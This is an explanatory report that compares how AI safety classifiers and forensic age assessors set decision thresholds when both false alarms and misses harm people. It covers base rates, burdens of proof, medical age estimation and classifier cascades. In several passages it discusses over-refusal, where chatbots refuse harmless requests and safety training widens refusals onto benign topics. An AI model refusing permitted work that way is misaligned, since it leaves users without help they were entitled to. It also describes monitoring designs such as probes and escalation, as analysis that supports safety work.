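# Setting thresholds for AI safety classifiers when both kinds of error harm people: lessons from forensic age assessment

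## Thresholds, errors and burdens of proof: the background

Forensic age assessment is the practice of estimating a living person's age for a legal purpose, usually because the person has no reliable documents and the law treats children and adults differently. An AI safety classifier is a program that scores how strongly a message or a whole conversation resembles some kind of harm. The two have little in common technically, but in both, someone must turn uncertain evidence about a person into a yes or a no, and a mistake in either direction can hurt someone.

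Suppose a boy lands on the English coast in a small boat, without a passport, and says he is 16. The immigration officer thinks he might be 19. The boy needs somewhere to sleep tonight, either in a local authority's care among other children or in accommodation for adults, so the officer cannot wait for certainty. Or suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a former employer, and the chatbot operator's classifier scores the message 0.6 for planned violence on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator can let the chatbot answer as usual, have it refuse, close the account or call the police. The user may be planning an attack or writing a thriller.

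### Scores, thresholds and four errors

The 0.6 is a *score*, the number a classifier or test gives a case. A higher score means stronger evidence that the case belongs to the category in question. A *threshold* is the score or probability at which a decision-maker acts. A company would act on the message if its threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.7.

UK immigration officers also apply a threshold when they make the *initial age decision*, the first decision on arrival whether to treat a claimant as a child or an adult. Under the Home Office's guidance for these officers, *Assessing age* (2026), they may treat someone as an adult on appearance and demeanour alone only if these "very strongly" suggest that the person is "significantly over 18". Two officers must reach that view independently. The guidance deliberately attaches no specific age to "significantly over 18", but it gives 16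 to 20 as an example of the borderline range, where appearance and demeanour must not be the sole basis for a decision.

Each practice can go wrong in two ways, and the usual statistical names for these errors are easy to misread. In AI work, "positive" normally means "judged harmful", as it does in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a filter for chatbot prompts. In the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide to software that estimates age from a photograph, a "false positive" is a person wrongly judged to be over the age threshold. A study designed to identify minors could use the same term for a person wrongly judged to be under it. From here on, this report therefore uses the names in the middle column below instead of "false positive" and "false negative".

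| What happens | Name | Common label |
|---|---|---|
| A safety classifier acts against something harmless | False alarm | False positive |
| A safety classifier fails to act on something harmful | Miss | False negative |
| Officials treat a 16-year-old as 18 or over | Child treated as an adult | False positive, if "positive" means over 18 |
| Officials treat a 20-year-old as under 18 | Adult treated as a child | False negative, if "positive" means over 18 |

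(One sort of false alarm has its own name, *over-refusal*: an AI system's refusal of a request that was harmless.)

Pairing the rows off requires a view about what the asylum system is for. If we think of adult treatment as something the state does *to* the claimant, a child treated as an adult is a false alarm. But we can equally think of the state as looking for children who need protection, which makes the same mistake a miss. This is a good reason to spell the two age errors out in full.

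### What moving a threshold can and cannot do

A company that raises its threshold flags fewer messages, so it gets fewer false alarms and more misses. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), a study of a detector for unsafe requests that combine text and images, found this pattern when the detector's threshold changed. The researchers chose 0.4 to keep false refusals low, and added that a different deployment might reasonably want a different setting.

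The effect of changing a threshold depends on which cases lie near it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tested a system on two sets of harmful prompts. On AdvBench, whose requests are blatantly harmful, the system rarely gave an answer across a wide range of thresholds. On the unsafe part of XSTest, where the harmful prompts are worded much like harmless ones, it answered substantially more of them as the threshold rose. Age assessment at a border is similar, because a child of seven or a man of fifty is easy to classify and the difficult cases are people who could be 17 or 19. The study also found no single best threshold. A threshold of 0.60 was best for picking out harmful prompts, while 0.74 gave the best balance when the researchers scored a complete system's final decisions.

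Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared models by setting each one's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items, then measuring how much harm it caught. The paper's own classifier caught 93.2% of harmful chatbot responses, and the next best model caught 65.7%. Because false alarms were held to the same limit, the extra catches come from scores that separate harmful from harmless content more sharply. A company could give up some of those catches to reduce false alarms and still make fewer errors of both kinds than with the next best model. In age assessment, a genuine birth certificate also reduces both errors. A second reviewer helps only insofar as they see something that the first reviewer, or the classifier, did not.

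### Why most flags can be wrong

The *base rate* is the share of cases that truly belong to the category. When it is low, even a very good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of a million messages are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones.

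- Of the 100 harmful messages, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 999,900 harmless messages, it flags about 1,000.
- A reviewer who opens the queue therefore finds about 1,095 flags, of which 95, or about 9%, are right.

We can also calculate the 9% using odds. Before the test, the odds that a message is harmful are about 1 to 10,000. A flag is 950 times as likely on a harmful message as on a harmless one (95% divided by 0.1%), so it multiplies the odds by 950. Even that large increase only brings the odds to about 1 to 10.5, or a probability of about 9%.

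Raising the threshold gives the reviewer fewer false alarms, but more harmful messages get through. If the stricter setting caught 70 of the 100 harmful messages and flagged 0.01% of the harmless ones, there would be about 100 false alarms, and 41% of flags would be right. Misses would rise from 5 to 30.

A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some harms. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where an accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. The 5% limit in the Iris comparison is very loose for base rates this low, since it would allow around 50,000 false alarms in a million mostly harmless messages.

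Test results can hide the effect of a low base rate, because researchers often test on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. On such a set, 99.9% of the invented classifier's flags would be right. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, warns against using such figures to predict what moderators will see, and recalculates its own results for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

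The score of 0.6 for planned violence means a 60% chance only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that about 60% of the cases it scores at 0.6 belong to the category, and likewise for every other score. A classifier calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. Suppose it was perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the messages were harmful. There, a score of 0.6 moves the odds from even to 3 to 2, so the evidence from the message multiplies the odds by 1.5. In traffic where 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of about 1 in 6,700. This assumes that harmful and harmless messages each look the same in both places, which is optimistic. A company that read the score as a 60% chance would overestimate the probability by a factor of about 4,000.

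POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, reports 6,400 age dispute cases in the year to March 2026, in which officials initially assessed 43% of the claimants as adults. That figure is not the true base rate, because 17% of the people initially judged adult between July and December 2025 later turned out to be children. But it does suggest that neither adults nor children are rare among claimants, unlike a target group of 100 cases in a million. Age assessment is difficult because people whose age is in doubt tend to be close to 18, where appearance is a poor guide and medical methods cannot settle the matter either.

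### Burdens, standards and the benefit of the doubt

Courts handle the same problem with rules of proof. The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be for the party with the burden to win. The standard works as a threshold on probability, and the burden determines which side of it undecided cases fall on.

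The Nationality and Borders Act 2022 sets the balance of probabilities as the standard for full age assessments by councils and the national assessment board, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. If an assessor thinks it exactly 50% likely that the boy described earlier is under 18, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. He loses if he has to prove that he is a child, and wins if the official has to prove that he is an adult. At 51% he wins either way, so under this standard the burden only settles ties. Under a stricter standard, the burden matters in many more cases. If officials had to be 95% sure of adulthood, they would have to treat the boy as a child even when they thought it 90% likely that he was an adult.

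In UK law, who must prove a disputed age depends on the type of proceeding. According to the Home Office, a person who appeals against an asylum refusal bears the burden of proof. The standard of proof in these appeals used to be a "reasonable degree of likelihood", which is lower than the balance of probabilities, but the department interprets the 2022 Act as having raised it. When a court reviews an age assessment directly, neither side bears the burden, and the judge decides which age is more probable.

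The *benefit of the doubt* is a rule that resolves remaining uncertainty in favour of a named person or group. It can take the form of a very demanding threshold, as in the initial age decision, where an officer who merely thinks the boy is probably 19 must still treat him as a child while others look further into his age. (Shops do something similar for the opposite purpose. They set a *challenge age*, a cut-off above the legal age, often 25 for sales restricted to over-18s, so that customers who look slightly older than 18 still have to show proof.)

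It can also apply at the end, after every other step has failed. Fernández de Angulo (2026) explains that under the EU's new asylum procedure, officials start with an assessment by several professions, may turn to medical tests only if that is inconclusive, and must presume the applicant is a minor if the tests are inconclusive too. How often this presumption applies depends on how much doubt is enough to trigger it. *Age assessment and representation of unaccompanied minors* (2026), an EU Council paper, gives the condition as "if doubts remain", a phrase with no number in it. An official who still has doubts at a 10% chance of childhood is applying a far more protective threshold than one who has doubts only near 50%, where the presumption would only break ties.

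The default can also be adulthood. *Member States' practices regarding age assessment of third country nationals* (2026) quotes Polish law, which treats a foreigner who claims to be a minor as an adult if there is no consent to the medical examination.

### What turns on the answer

In the UK, the age decision affects a young asylum seeker's care, asylum interview, permission to stay and risk of detention. An unaccompanied child goes into local authority care. A caseworker trained to interview children conducts the asylum interview, with a responsible adult in the room. If the claim fails, a child under 17 and a half may still receive limited permission to stay where the home country has no adequate arrangements to receive them. The Home Office may detain unaccompanied children only in very exceptional circumstances.

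Someone treated as an adult loses all of this, lives in adult asylum accommodation if destitute, and may face detention. If officers identify them as having steered the boat, they can be on remand in an adult prison very shortly after landing. If the person was in fact a child, detention outside the narrow limits for children was unlawful even if officials reasonably believed the person was an adult, and the department may have to pay damages. In the EU, unaccompanied minors are also exempt from the border asylum procedure unless they threaten national security or public order, according to slides by Isabela Atanasiu of the European Commission in *Age assessments and representation* (2026).

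Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, points out that the initial age decision comes before anyone has considered the asylum claim. The decision requires no social worker and carries no right of appeal, and the claimant can challenge it legally only through judicial review.

An adult treated as a child gains those protections, and the danger falls on the children who share a home or a classroom with this stranger. These children have no part in the case and will usually not know that anyone doubted the person's age.

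AI companies face the same conflict between the interests of the person they act against and those of the people they might protect. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because referrals had a separate threshold. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports the police's allegation that the account's owner went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today under its revised criteria. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has since sued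 the company for failing to notify the authorities.

A lower threshold for calling the police also harms people when the suspicion is wrong. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT a plan to kill his son. The authorities held him for 54 days after a tip from OpenAI reached Brazil through the FBI. His lawyer denies guilt and says that investigators received only the man's side of the conversation. Nobody has yet established whether the tip was a false alarm or prevented a killing, and the published total of more than 200 referrals in three months does not show how many were mistaken. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, notes that even a refusal can itself be harmful in some high-risk situations.

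People disagree about the *cost ratio*, meaning how many times worse one error is than the other. The boy, the foster carer, the chatbot user and the possible victim would each give a different figure. If everyone agreed on it, choosing a threshold would be mostly a technical matter. *Contested costs* are error costs on which the affected people or institutions disagree, so that there is no single cost ratio everyone accepts. There are four competing views on how to set a threshold when costs are contested.

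- **Expected cost:** put a figure on the harm of each error, and set the threshold where the total expected harm is smallest.
- **The graver error:** decide which error is worse, keep it below a fixed limit, and give the benefit of the doubt to whoever would suffer it.
- **The balance of probabilities:** treat each case as whatever it more probably is, and favour neither error.
- **Inquiry:** let a score decide only who looks at the case next, and never let it settle the outcome alone.

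## Why medical evidence cannot settle whether someone is 18

The boy on the English coast has no birth certificate, but his bones and teeth are still developing or have only recently stopped. Doctors can see how far they have developed, but the law depends on his age in years. Because people develop at different speeds, a scan gives the official a range of possible ages. Near 18, that range usually includes both children and adults.

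### How doctors get from an image to an age

To estimate age, doctors mainly use X-rays of the hand and wrist, X-rays of the wisdom teeth, CT scans of the collarbone and MRI scans of the knee. Each shows a part of the body that matures through a fixed series of stages. Doctors identify the stage and look up the ages at which people in a *reference sample*, a group with documented birth dates, were at that stage.

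In a hand X-ray, the doctor looks at the ends of the long bones. A child's bone has a separate end piece, with a plate of cartilage between it and the shaft. The cartilage gradually turns to bone until the two pieces fuse. The doctor then finds the closest match to the X-ray in an atlas, usually the one Greulich and Pyle published in 1959.

Dentists grade the development of wisdom teeth from A to H. Stages A to D cover the crown and E to H the root, according to *Pros and cons for the medical age assessments in unaccompanied minors* (De Sanctis, Soliman and colleagues, 2016). The tip of the root is still open at stage G and has closed by stage H, when the tooth is fully developed.

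The collarbone matures last. A thin flake of bone appears at the end next to the breastbone, then fuses with the shaft. Forensic doctors usually examine it by CT, which combines X-rays from many angles, and grade its development in stages from 1 to 5. Fusion is complete at stage 4, and the scar it leaves has disappeared by stage 5. An MRI of the knee, which involves no radiation, shows the cartilage near the end of the thigh bone as a line that thins and then vanishes with age.

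The Home Office asked the Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee which methods the UK could use to assess age. The table gives published figures from the committee's report, *Biological evaluation methods to assist in assessing the age* (2023).

| Method | Age by which half have finished | Standard deviation, females | Standard deviation, males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and wrist X-ray | 18.7 (males) | 0.3 to 1.4 years | 0.2 to 2 years |
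| Wisdom-tooth X-ray | 18.7 to 20.8 (males, seven samples) | 1.5 to 2 years | 1.5 to 2 years |
| Knee MRI | 17.3 (females), 18.7 (males) | 0.6 to 2.5 years | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Collarbone MRI | About 23.5 | 1.3 to 3 years | 2 to 3 years |

The standard deviation measures how widely people's true ages are spread around the estimate. If it is two years and the ages follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people estimated to be 18 are between 16 and 20, and about 95% are between 14 and 22.

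The committee left out collarbone CT because of its radiation dose. *Comparing a common clavicle maturation-based age estimation method to ordinary regression analyses* (2024) found that the method's established tables gave an average error of 2.57 years in 198 people aged 25 or under. A statistical correction reduced the error to 1.54 years.

A method with a small average error can still misclassify many people at the 18-year line. *Adult Age Threshold Estimation Using Radiographic Evaluation of Wrist–Hand Skeletal Maturation* (Bianchi, Focardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of about six months for hand X-rays, but that figure comes from three Italian studies of ordinary patients, few of them over 18. In studies that tested the 18-year line itself, the X-rays misclassified about 30% of adults as children and 14% of children as adults. The researchers rated the certainty of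 this evidence as very low because the studies disagreed so much.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Much of the spread is natural variation between people of the same age. In Zurich, researchers X-rayed the hands of 119 boys every year on their birthdays. The boys grew up in the same place, and their ages were known. At 18, 28% had a fully mature hand, and at 19, 38% still did not. Sharper images would show each boy's stage more clearly, but the boys would still have reached it at different ages. Mostad, Schmeling and Tamsen (2021), in *Mathematically optimal decisions in forensic age assessment*, expect that future methods will also predict age only approximately.

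Doctors can reduce the problem by combining evidence from parts of the body that develop partly independently. In the UK committee's figures, 25% of males have a mature knee at 18 and 11% have a finished wisdom tooth, but only about 3% have both. The 3% is correct only if, among people of the same age, those whose knees mature early are no more likely to have early wisdom teeth. Mostad and colleagues found a weak link between the two in 542 German volunteers, so the true figure is probably slightly higher. Requiring both signs would also fail to identify most 20-year-old men as adults, since only about 38% would have both on the committee's curves.

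Readers can also disagree about the stage. For hand X-rays, Bianchi and colleagues found eight studies with agreement scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but one study scored only 0.40 for female hands. In *Forensic age estimation in males by MRI based on the medial epiphysis of the clavicle* (2022), three readers graded the collarbones of 338 males without knowing their ages, and agreed only moderately. The study proposed a late substage, 3c, as evidence of adulthood. The youngest male at that stage was 19.4, but a reader who mistook an earlier stage for 3c could make a child look like an adult. Training and second readings help reduce such errors, but they don't stop a 17-year-old whose bones really are at an advanced stage from being mistaken for an adult.

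The reference sample may also differ from the person under examination. In the seven samples the UK committee compared, the share of males with a fully developed wisdom tooth at 18 ranged from 3% to 30%. Results from knee scans vary just as much. In *Magnetic resonance imaging of the knee for chronological age estimation*, Ording Muller, Adolfsson and colleagues (2023) calculated how often each study's results would lead doctors to classify 17-year-olds as adults. The rate ranged from 6% to 43% for boys and from 26% to 85% for girls. The rates differ partly because the studies defined a mature knee differently and used different scanner settings.

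Celik Yabul, Hocaoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Age Estimation of the Knee with 3D MEDIC MRI*, applied a French five-stage system to 309 hospital patients in Istanbul. The youngest girl with a completely fused knee was 14.7 and the youngest boy was 16.1. In the original French sample, nobody had reached that stage before 22, so a doctor who relied on the French data would have put the 16.1-year-old boy's age at 22 or more. Scanner settings or the patients' living conditions may explain the difference, but the study could not separate the two.

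Many researchers think that poverty, nutrition and illness affect the timing of bone development more than ethnicity does. If hardship has slowed someone's development, they will look younger than they are, and officials are more likely to treat an adult as a child. If the person comes from a group that matures earlier than the reference sample, officials are more likely to treat a child as an adult. Often no reference sample matches the person well. *Age assessment in unaccompanied minors* (Cummaudo, Obertova and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 46 European practitioners. The people these practitioners examined came most often from sub-Saharan Africa, one of the regions with the least reference data. Practitioners without suitable data used data from the nearest population they could find, or from Europeans.

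Expert reviewers have drawn different conclusions from evidence like this. Ording Muller and colleagues reviewed knee MRI for a Swedish government agency and found too little evidence to support using it to estimate age. Klingberg, Benchimol and colleagues (2023), in *How old are you?*, reached a similar conclusion about fully developed wisdom teeth. The UK committee recommended both methods, but only in combination with others and for a more limited purpose than deciding whether someone is 18.

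### Finished bones and the age of the sample

A half-formed tooth root indicates both a minimum and a maximum plausible age, but a fully formed root indicates only a minimum, because the tooth looks much the same at 20 and at 40. The hand, knee and collarbone have the same limitation once their bones finish developing.

The collarbone is the most useful of these because it finishes developing late. According to *Development of an open-source 3D imaging method for forensic age estimation* (2025), it is the only part of the body from which doctors can currently prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone is over 18 or 21. In *Forensic age estimation of adolescents using computed tomography of the clavicles* (2024), Vamberszky and Uhl tested the rule that a man with a finished collarbone is over 21. Among 71 men aged 18 to 20, they found one exception, a muscular lumberjack aged 20 years and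 10 months whose collarbone had fused on one side. He was still well over 18, so a finished collarbone is strong evidence of adulthood. But the other 70 men were also adults, and their collarbones were unfinished. The test therefore works well for people in their mid-twenties but is little help to officials when someone might be 17 or 19.

People stay in the finished stage of development for life, so the average age of people at that stage depends heavily on the ages researchers included. The UK committee's report contains data on 45 Malaysian males at each year of age from 15 to 25. Those with a finished wisdom tooth were 22.9 years old on average. If the researchers had stopped at 21, the average would have been 20.5. A doctor who used 22.9 as an estimate of someone's age would therefore estimate more than two years higher because the study included people aged 22 to 25.

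*Applicability, reliability, and accuracy of age-at-death estimation methods* (2025) explains that estimates take on the age structure of the reference sample, an effect researchers call *age mimicry*. Age mimicry also affects unfinished stages. A sample with too many young people lowers the estimates, and one with too many older people raises them, according to *Studying eruption patterns of mandibular third molars for forensic age assessment* (2024).

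### One tooth, several reports

Suppose a young man says he is 17, and an X-ray shows a fully formed wisdom tooth. In the UK committee's report, one sample of Hispanic males in Texas had such a tooth in 21 of 127 cases at age 17 (about 17%), 39% of cases at 18 and 90% at 21. We can use the data for ages 15 to 21 to calculate several answers a doctor might give.

| Form of report | Result |
|---|---|
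| Average age, with standard deviation | 19.5 years, plus or minus 1.5 |
| Probability of being over 18, if every age from 15 to 21 is equally common | 91% |
| Probability of being over 18, if every age from 16 to 19 is equally common | 77% |
| The same, if three-quarters of those tested are 16 or 17 and the rest 18 or 19 | 53% |
| Likelihood ratio, 21 against 17 | 5.5 |
| Likelihood ratio, 18 against 17 | 2.4 |
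| Is the claimed age possible? | Yes |

Two reports on the same tooth, using the same reference sample, can lead officials to different conclusions. An official who reads "91% likely to be an adult" may well consider the question settled, while one who reads that 17 is possible may conclude that the X-ray has changed nothing.

Practitioners most commonly report an average age with a margin. In Cummaudo and colleagues' survey, 25 of 46 did so when an authority asked whether someone was under or over 18. The result here, 19.5 plus or minus 1.5, does not reliably place the man between 18 and 21, because a margin of one standard deviation typically leaves out about a third of people and the average shifts with the age mix of the sample.

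Officials want to know how likely it is that a person is over 18. A doctor cannot work out that probability from teeth alone, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of people of each age among those tested. Nobody knows the base rate, since the purpose of the test is to find out people's ages. Klingberg and colleagues object that assuming a figure makes the reasoning circular. Mostad and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that caseworkers choose from a menu of starting assumptions, based on what is known about each person's background, and that authorities refine the menu as results accumulate.

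The maximum age assumed by a model is easy to overlook, but a higher maximum makes the model more likely to classify someone as over 18. *Age prediction in sub-adults based on MRI segmentation* (2023) describes a model that assumes nobody is over 23, while another tool uses a maximum of 20.5 for teeth. Published probabilities also depend on the ages of the people tested. *Testing international techniques for the radiographic assessment of third molar maturation* (2021) reports that a male with a finished upper right wisdom tooth is 73.4% likely to be an adult, but that percentage would change in a younger or older group.

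A likelihood ratio doesn't require a base rate. It is how many times as common a finding is at one age as at another, so it measures only what the X-ray adds, and the official still has to combine it with the other evidence. The UK committee recommended considering this approach, and described a ratio below 10 as weak evidence and one above 100 as strong. On that scale, the tooth is weak evidence even that someone is 21 rather than 17.

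The ratio depends on which two ages the doctor compares, though. Scans distinguish 17 from 21 much better than 17 from 18. In the committee's main example, a young man claims to be 17 years and 7 months old, and social workers think he is 21 years and 7 months. If his hand and wisdom teeth are mature but his collarbone is not, the scans favour the older age by 56 to 1. If none of them are mature, the scans favour his claim by 375 to 1, which the committee calls strong evidence. But the legal question is whether he is under 18. If we use the committee's curves to compare his claim with 18 years and 7 months, the 56 falls to about 7 and the 375 to less than 2.

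The committee's first, more cautious recommendation was that doctors should report only whether the claimed age is possible, without estimating an age or saying whether the person is over 18. The committee reasoned that no method is precise enough to do more, and that no reference sample can match everyone's background. This kind of report reflects the limits of the evidence and makes it harder for an official to mistake a group average for a measurement of one person's age.

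Assessing whether a claimed age is possible still involves a judgement about how rare something must be before a doctor calls it impossible. In the Korean, Malaysian and Thai samples that the committee used, none of the 158 males aged 17 had a finished wisdom tooth. If a male with a finished wisdom tooth says he is 17, a doctor working from those samples might report that the claim is not supported, while a colleague with the Texas data would say that it is possible. A "possible" claim may also be false. By the Texas standard, a finished wisdom tooth in a man of 40 would be consistent with a claim to be 17. The official then has to rely on other evidence, or on a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

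### Should doctors take part?

Doctors disagree about whether they should estimate age for the authorities at all. Messelken, Crouse and Winkler argued in *When childhood ends* (2015), an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, that a doctor's first duty is to the patient's health, and that estimating age for the authorities is not a core medical task. The examination can distress young people who have lived through war, and X-rays expose them to radiation without treating anything. The results may then help the state detain them. The editorial says doctors must decide for themselves whether to refuse on grounds of conscience.

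Mishori (2019), in *The Use of Age Assessment in the Context of Child Migration*, goes further and calls these procedures an unethical use of science and medicine, but the case she opens with is more ambiguous. US officials put a 17-year-old from Honduras in an adult detention centre, where other detainees threatened him. They moved him only after a dental examination suggested that he was 16 or 17. Mishori points out that, with a two-year margin of error, the examination could easily have suggested that he was an adult. That is true, but without the examination he might have stayed in the adult centre.

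Supporters similarly argue that if doctors refuse to take part, officials and social workers will still decide by other means. The UK committee noted that nobody had tested the accuracy or consistency of the social workers' interviews used in Britain. Those interviews can also be long and distressing. The committee thought that better evidence would help real children get care sooner and keep adults out of children's homes. In Cummaudo and colleagues' survey, 35 practitioners accepted the use of radiation for this purpose, 7 did not, and 4 were unsure. The respondents were mainly forensic pathologists who do this work, so the result does not show what doctors in general think.

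Radiation is a weak objection to some methods and a stronger one to others. The committee puts the dose from a hand X-ray at less than 0.001 millisieverts and from a panoramic dental X-ray at 0.018. A transatlantic flight gives about 0.08. A chest CT gives 6.6, more than two years of natural background radiation in the UK. Scanning only the collarbones would give less, but CT still gives the highest dose of any method, and it is the method forensic doctors trust most to prove adulthood. The committee preferred MRI where possible and wanted X-rays phased out eventually.

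Consent is harder to resolve. Messelken and colleagues argue that a young person does not consent freely if refusal means that officials will treat them as an adult, as the Polish law quoted earlier provides. The committee agreed that refusal should have no automatic consequences. In the European survey, however, 10 of the 46 practitioners said that the young person is not told what refusing would mean.

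The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The BMJ editorial accepts age estimation as a last resort, provided that trained doctors do it, children receive the protection they are due, and the person is assigned the youngest age consistent with the findings. It prefers interviews that consider a young person's maturity as a whole, but concedes that these may be no more accurate. The main factual question is whether adding scans to interviews would reduce wrong decisions, and nobody can answer it until someone measures how often the interviews are wrong.

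## How AI safety classifiers turn a score into an action

Age assessors are estimating a fact, because everyone has a birth date even if nobody can prove it. A safety classifier predicts whether a text falls under a policy that an AI company wrote, and two people who know all the facts may still disagree about that. When the company decides how to act on the prediction, it has more options than an immigration officer, who can only choose between child and adult.

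### From a message to a score

Many classifiers are language models, which give a probability to every possible next word. The developer shows the classifier a message, asks whether the message is safe, and makes it begin an answer in which the next word has to be "Safe" or "Unsafe". The message about a former employer would get its score of 0.6 for planned violence if "Unsafe" received 60% of the two words' combined probability.

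*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) compares scores calculated this way with a simpler method, asking the classifier how confident it is. The simpler method worked much worse, and on several test sets it caught nothing once the researchers limited false alarms to 1%.

A *probe* is a kind of classifier that needs much less computation than a separate classifier model. As a chatbot processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces thousands of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how Anthropic uses probes to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized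 open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The score can also change while the chatbot is writing. In Anthropic's design, a flag at any point blocks the rest of the answer, so one odd word could cut off a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's output over neighbouring tokens, so only a sustained run of suspicious text raises the score.

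### Trained refusals and separate classifiers

A chatbot can also refuse without a classifier, because developers train it on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of this kind of training, describes the result as a probability of refusal for each prompt. Ideally, the probability would be 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for all others. But training a chatbot to refuse more harmful prompts can also make it refuse more harmless prompts on the same topics.

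A trained refusal has no threshold that the company can look up and move, so to change the chatbot's behaviour the company has to retrain it or give it different instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's September model, reports results with and without instructions. Without any, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions it receives on the claude.ai website, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. Much like a lower threshold, the instructions reduced misses and slightly increased false alarms.

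A separate classifier monitors a chatbot without changing it. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the chatbot's answer. Cunningham and colleagues use an *exchange classifier*, which checks both together, because an answer can be hard to judge without the question. A probe uses the chatbot's internal activity instead of the text. The company can move the threshold for any of these without retraining the chatbot.

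Most large companies use both trained refusals and separate classifiers. A harmless request gets a full answer only if it passes every layer, so the false-alarm rate of one layer does not measure how often the whole product refuses harmless requests.

### One score, many possible actions

Once a company has a score, it can choose from a ladder of actions, some much harsher than others.

| Action | What a false alarm costs the user | Who can put it right |
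|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer | Some useful detail | The user, by explaining or asking again |
| Answer from a weaker model | Some quality | The user, by rephrasing |
| Refusal | The whole answer | The user, by rephrasing or going elsewhere |
| Account limits | Answers to later harmless requests as well | The company |
| Ban | The account and any work stored in it | The company, if it accepts an appeal |
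| Report to police | Possibly a search, questioning or detention | Nobody, fully |

A cautious answer might explain in general terms how a toxin affects the body but leave out anything a poisoner could use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes another intermediate step, which is to use a weaker model. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about biology. This limits help with dangerous questions while still giving a student with a harmless question an answer.

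Account limits apply a judgement about one message to later ones. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The same question can therefore get an answer on one account and a refusal on another. (ChatGPT's age prediction also changes how the product treats a whole account, but based on the user's probable age.) There is a good statistical reason to refuse more requests from previously flagged users if they have a higher base rate of harmful requests. But a user whose original flag was a false alarm will now get more false alarms.

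Each action needs its own threshold because the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the action. The invented classifier described earlier flagged 95 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the company answers each flagged message cautiously, about 1,000 people get a vaguer reply than they deserved. If it reports each flagged message to the police, about 1,000 of those reports are about people who have done nothing wrong.

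False alarms also accumulate. Suppose each harmless message has a 0.05% chance of triggering a false alarm. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages then has about a 39% chance of triggering at least one, assuming the errors are independent. That is tolerable if a false alarm leads only to a single refusal, but if the company banned people after one flag, it would ban more than a third of its harmless heavy users.

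Raising the threshold on the score used for refusals is not always enough to justify a ban or a police report. A refusal depends on whether the text, or the answer to it, would be harmful, but a ban or a report depends on what the person is likely to do, which the score may not measure. A classifier might correctly give a thriller writer's murder scene a score of 0.95 for violent content. To judge the writer's intentions, the company needs other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation, the account's history and a human reviewer's opinion.

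The threshold for each action depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. The harshest action therefore shouldn't always have the highest threshold, because a miss can also do more harm when the action is harsher. If a company fails to refuse one request, the user gets one answer, which they might have found elsewhere, but someone may die if it fails to report a real plan. This is why OpenAI's separate threshold for police referrals became so controversial after Tumbler Ridge.

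### Cheap checks first, stronger checks second

Many companies use two classifiers because the stronger one takes too much compute to run on every message. A weaker classifier that needs less compute checks everything, but it makes too many mistakes to act on alone, so it passes suspicious cases to the stronger one, whose output determines the action.

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe checked every exchange and escalated about 5.5% to a second stage. The second stage flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, so fewer than one escalation in 100 led to a flag.

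The probe can have a low threshold because its false alarms only use extra computing time. Its misses are more serious because the exchanges it misses never reach the stronger classifier. If the probe escalates 98 of 100 harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 90% of those, the system catches about 88. Even a perfect second stage could not catch more than 98.

The second stage converts the scores from the probe and the stronger classifier to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and takes a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. If an exchange scores 0.9 on the probe and 0.3 on the classifier, the combined score is about 0.7. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores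 did with each other. Doctors assessing age combine evidence from knees and wisdom teeth for the same reason.

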